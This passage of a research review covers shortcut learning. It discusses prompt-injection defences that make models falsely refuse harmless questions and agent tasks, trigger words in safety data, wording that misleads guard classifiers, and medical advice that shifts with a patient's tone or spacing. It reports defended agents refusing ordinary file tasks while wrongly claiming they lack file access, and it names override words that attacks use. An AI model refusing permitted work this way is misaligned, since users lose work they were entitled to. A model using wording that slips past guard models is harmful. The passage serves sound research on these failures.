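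Both versions of Mistral have the same architecture, so the defence training must have caused the change. The researchers think the models learned that attacks tend to come late in a prompt. But they counted any missing answer as a refusal, so a model that stopped after the first question would score the same as one that classified the second as dangerous.

Llama with StruQ failed to answer 90% of the second questions, but this result is harder to interpret. Its second question was in a section of the prompt labelled "input". StruQ trains models to give instructions priority over data, so ignoring a question in that section may be close to the intended behavior. But the main instruction was to answer both questions.

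The evidence for an effect of topic is weaker. Li and colleagues expected defended models to do worse on subjects missing from their defence training, such as science and mathematics. With SecAlign, average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral and from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama. But these averages match the results of the two-question test, so unanswered second questions probably account for much of the drop. On first questions alone, Llama with SecAlign scored 55% on MMLU, down from 68% without a defence, but did slightly better than the undefended model on a set of difficult science questions. The researchers didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the remaining loss could be general damage from fine-tuning.

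### Agents that refuse ordinary tasks

A false refusal can do more damage when a model has to complete several steps. Li and Zhao (2026) tested defended models as agents in *The Autonomy Tax*. Agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a file search or a bank transfer. Each agent was given 97 harmless tasks, with up to ten steps per task.

| Model | Defence | Valid first step | Finished within ten steps |
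| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The last column apparently includes tasks that an agent finished with a wrong result, because the finished tasks and the timeouts add up to 100%.

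Models with SecAlign refused to take the first step in almost half of the tasks. When the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, Llama replied that it couldn't access files, even though the prompt listed tools for accessing them. The agent software treated the refusal as a temporary error and retried the request, but the model kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

Models with StruQ rarely refused, but about 70% of their first steps were commands that the software couldn't read. Llama usually recovered and finished 80.4% of the tasks, while Mistral usually didn't recover.

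These first-step failures happened before the agents had read any outside text. The researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, so some later failures may be reactions to those phrases. This may partly explain why Mistral with SecAlign finished only one of 97 tasks, despite taking a valid first step in more than half of them.

Li and Zhao attribute all of these failures to shortcuts in the defence training. They describe three features that are likely to correlate with attacks in the training data, though a harmless request can have all three. Attack examples often include words such as "ignore" and "override", while few harmless examples do. Injected instructions usually arrive in tool outputs, near the end of the prompt, so a late position also predicts an attack. Security tasks such as checking a user's identity are also over-represented among the attacks.

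False refusals of technical texts fit this account. The test used 61 harmless texts containing trigger words, 30 of them general and 31 about security. Llama with StruQ refused about 70% of each group. With SecAlign, it refused only 1 of the general texts but 14 of those about security. For example, it accepted an instruction to override a timeout setting but refused one about bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. With SecAlign, the model seems to have learned to respond to a combination of word and context.

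The 61 texts don't show how common such refusals are, because Li and Zhao chose texts that undefended models handled correctly and defended ones refused. Shortcuts are also a doubtful explanation for StruQ's unreadable commands. A word or position that suggests an attack should cause a refusal, whereas a malformed command may mean that fine-tuning weakened a skill that the training examples didn't require.

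Defence training can do less damage than this. With Meta SecAlign, Meta's version of the method, the agent performed almost the same as with the undefended Llama 3, although Meta SecAlign is based on the newer Llama 3.1.

### Questions that begin with "Share"

The clearest evidence linking a correlation in safety data to false refusals comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the first words of the questions in VLGuard, a dataset used to train such models to refuse unsafe requests. More than 80% of the safe questions began with "what", and every question that began with "share" was unsafe.

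They then reworded safe questions to begin with "Share". A safety fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.5% of the original questions and 91.8% of the reworded ones. Before fine-tuning, the model had refused 0.4% of each set, so the original model did not treat the reworded questions as less safe. Replacing "Share" with a blank token made the fine-tuned model less likely to refuse.

Counts from the training data predicted which word would matter, as they did for the trigger words in SNLI. The comparison with the original model adds evidence that fine-tuning on those data caused the effect. Researchers could confirm that the first word was responsible by balancing the first words and retraining the model, as Murray and colleagues did with questions about inventions.

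Chen and colleagues tried a different remedy, unlearning, which trains a model on unsafe questions without giving it refusals to imitate. Two versions of this method reduced refusals of the "Share" questions to 11.7% and 7.6%. The second version usually responded to unsafe questions with irrelevant text instead of a refusal, so counting refusals could miss safe questions that it avoided in the same way. However, its accuracy on ordinary image questions fell by no more than two points, so it was still answering most questions normally.

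Imbalances in safety data can also let harmful content through. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that wording almost never labelled harmful in the training data could mislead guard models, the classifiers that check text for harmful content. Shaib and colleagues found that sentence patterns can also change whether a model refuses.

### Treatment advice that changes with tone and spacing

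A patient's writing style can also affect the medical advice a model gives. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med on messages from patients. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has deployed GPT-4 to help with patient messages and clinical notes. The researchers queried the models directly, so their results don't measure how well Epic's product performs.

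They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, and changed each text in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. They recorded whether each model's answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other medical resource. A model can give different answers to the same message, so they subtracted the change they saw when they repeated the original. The table shows how much the advice on managing at home changed, in percentage points above that baseline. The last column counts cases in which the changed text wrongly led a model to recommend managing at home, judged against clinicians' answers.

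| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful, dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The average accuracy of the advice didn't change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset these errors, but a patient can still receive worse advice because of a typing error. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

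Tone had the largest effect, but it is also the hardest to change without altering the medical content. A small Llama model rewrote the messages, and a more dramatic description can make a patient sound more seriously ill. The spacing and capitalization edits followed fixed rules, so they are better evidence that models respond to irrelevant details.

Gourabathina and colleagues separately tested diagnosis on 1,333 case descriptions, most of them based on medical licensing exams. Every edit they tried lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Adding extra spaces lowered it about as much as changing the patient's gender.

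A learned correlation could explain some of these effects, such as those of gender or tone, but is less likely to explain the effect of extra spaces, which, like misspellings, may produce unfamiliar tokens. The researchers conclude that the models are brittle in general, and don't claim that a particular edit reliably pushes advice in one direction.

### Comparing models with physicians

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a patient's message changes the advice of ten physicians and five models. They changed the patient's gender or tone, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

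They repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice before and after the change. The table shows the average change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points.

| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
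| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The comparison with the physicians is unfair because choosing cases on which they agreed with their earlier advice almost guarantees that they look consistent. But that choice also makes it less likely that the rewriting changed the medical facts, which strengthens the evidence against Qwen and DeepSeek in particular. MedGemma's answers hardly changed on two of the three decisions, but it was the least accurate model to begin with.

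The two studies also differ in the direction of the errors. In the 2025 study, edits often led models to recommend less care. In the 2026 study, models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and usually did so more often after an edit. The studies used different models, so each model may have its own associations between style and advice. No single association, such as one between dramatic language and minor illness, explains both results.

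### Exam questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed a familiar cue more simply, by replacing the correct option in 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though the researchers asked them to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, both of which are reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all six.

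Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions. But the altered questions are harder, because a model must be confident enough to reject every specific treatment or diagnosis rather than just recognise the best option. Physicians might do worse on them too, but the study didn't test any. Models may also have learned a different kind of shortcut, that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct. Adding the same option to questions where it is wrong would show whether models tend to avoid it.

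The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in *MedMCQA*, a large collection of medical exam questions, changed 59.1% of one medical model's answers. The model chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. Uncertainty could explain many of the changed answers, but not the preference for A.

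More recent models still benefit from seeing the answer choices. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, with and without the choices. Smaller models scored 10.1 points below larger ones with the choices and 13.4 points below without them, so the multiple-choice scores had understated the gap.

When the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer choices, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the questions. The models that did this most often also tended to score highest on the ordinary test. Some of the questions may have been in their training data, but a model with good medical knowledge could also infer a question from four related diagnoses.
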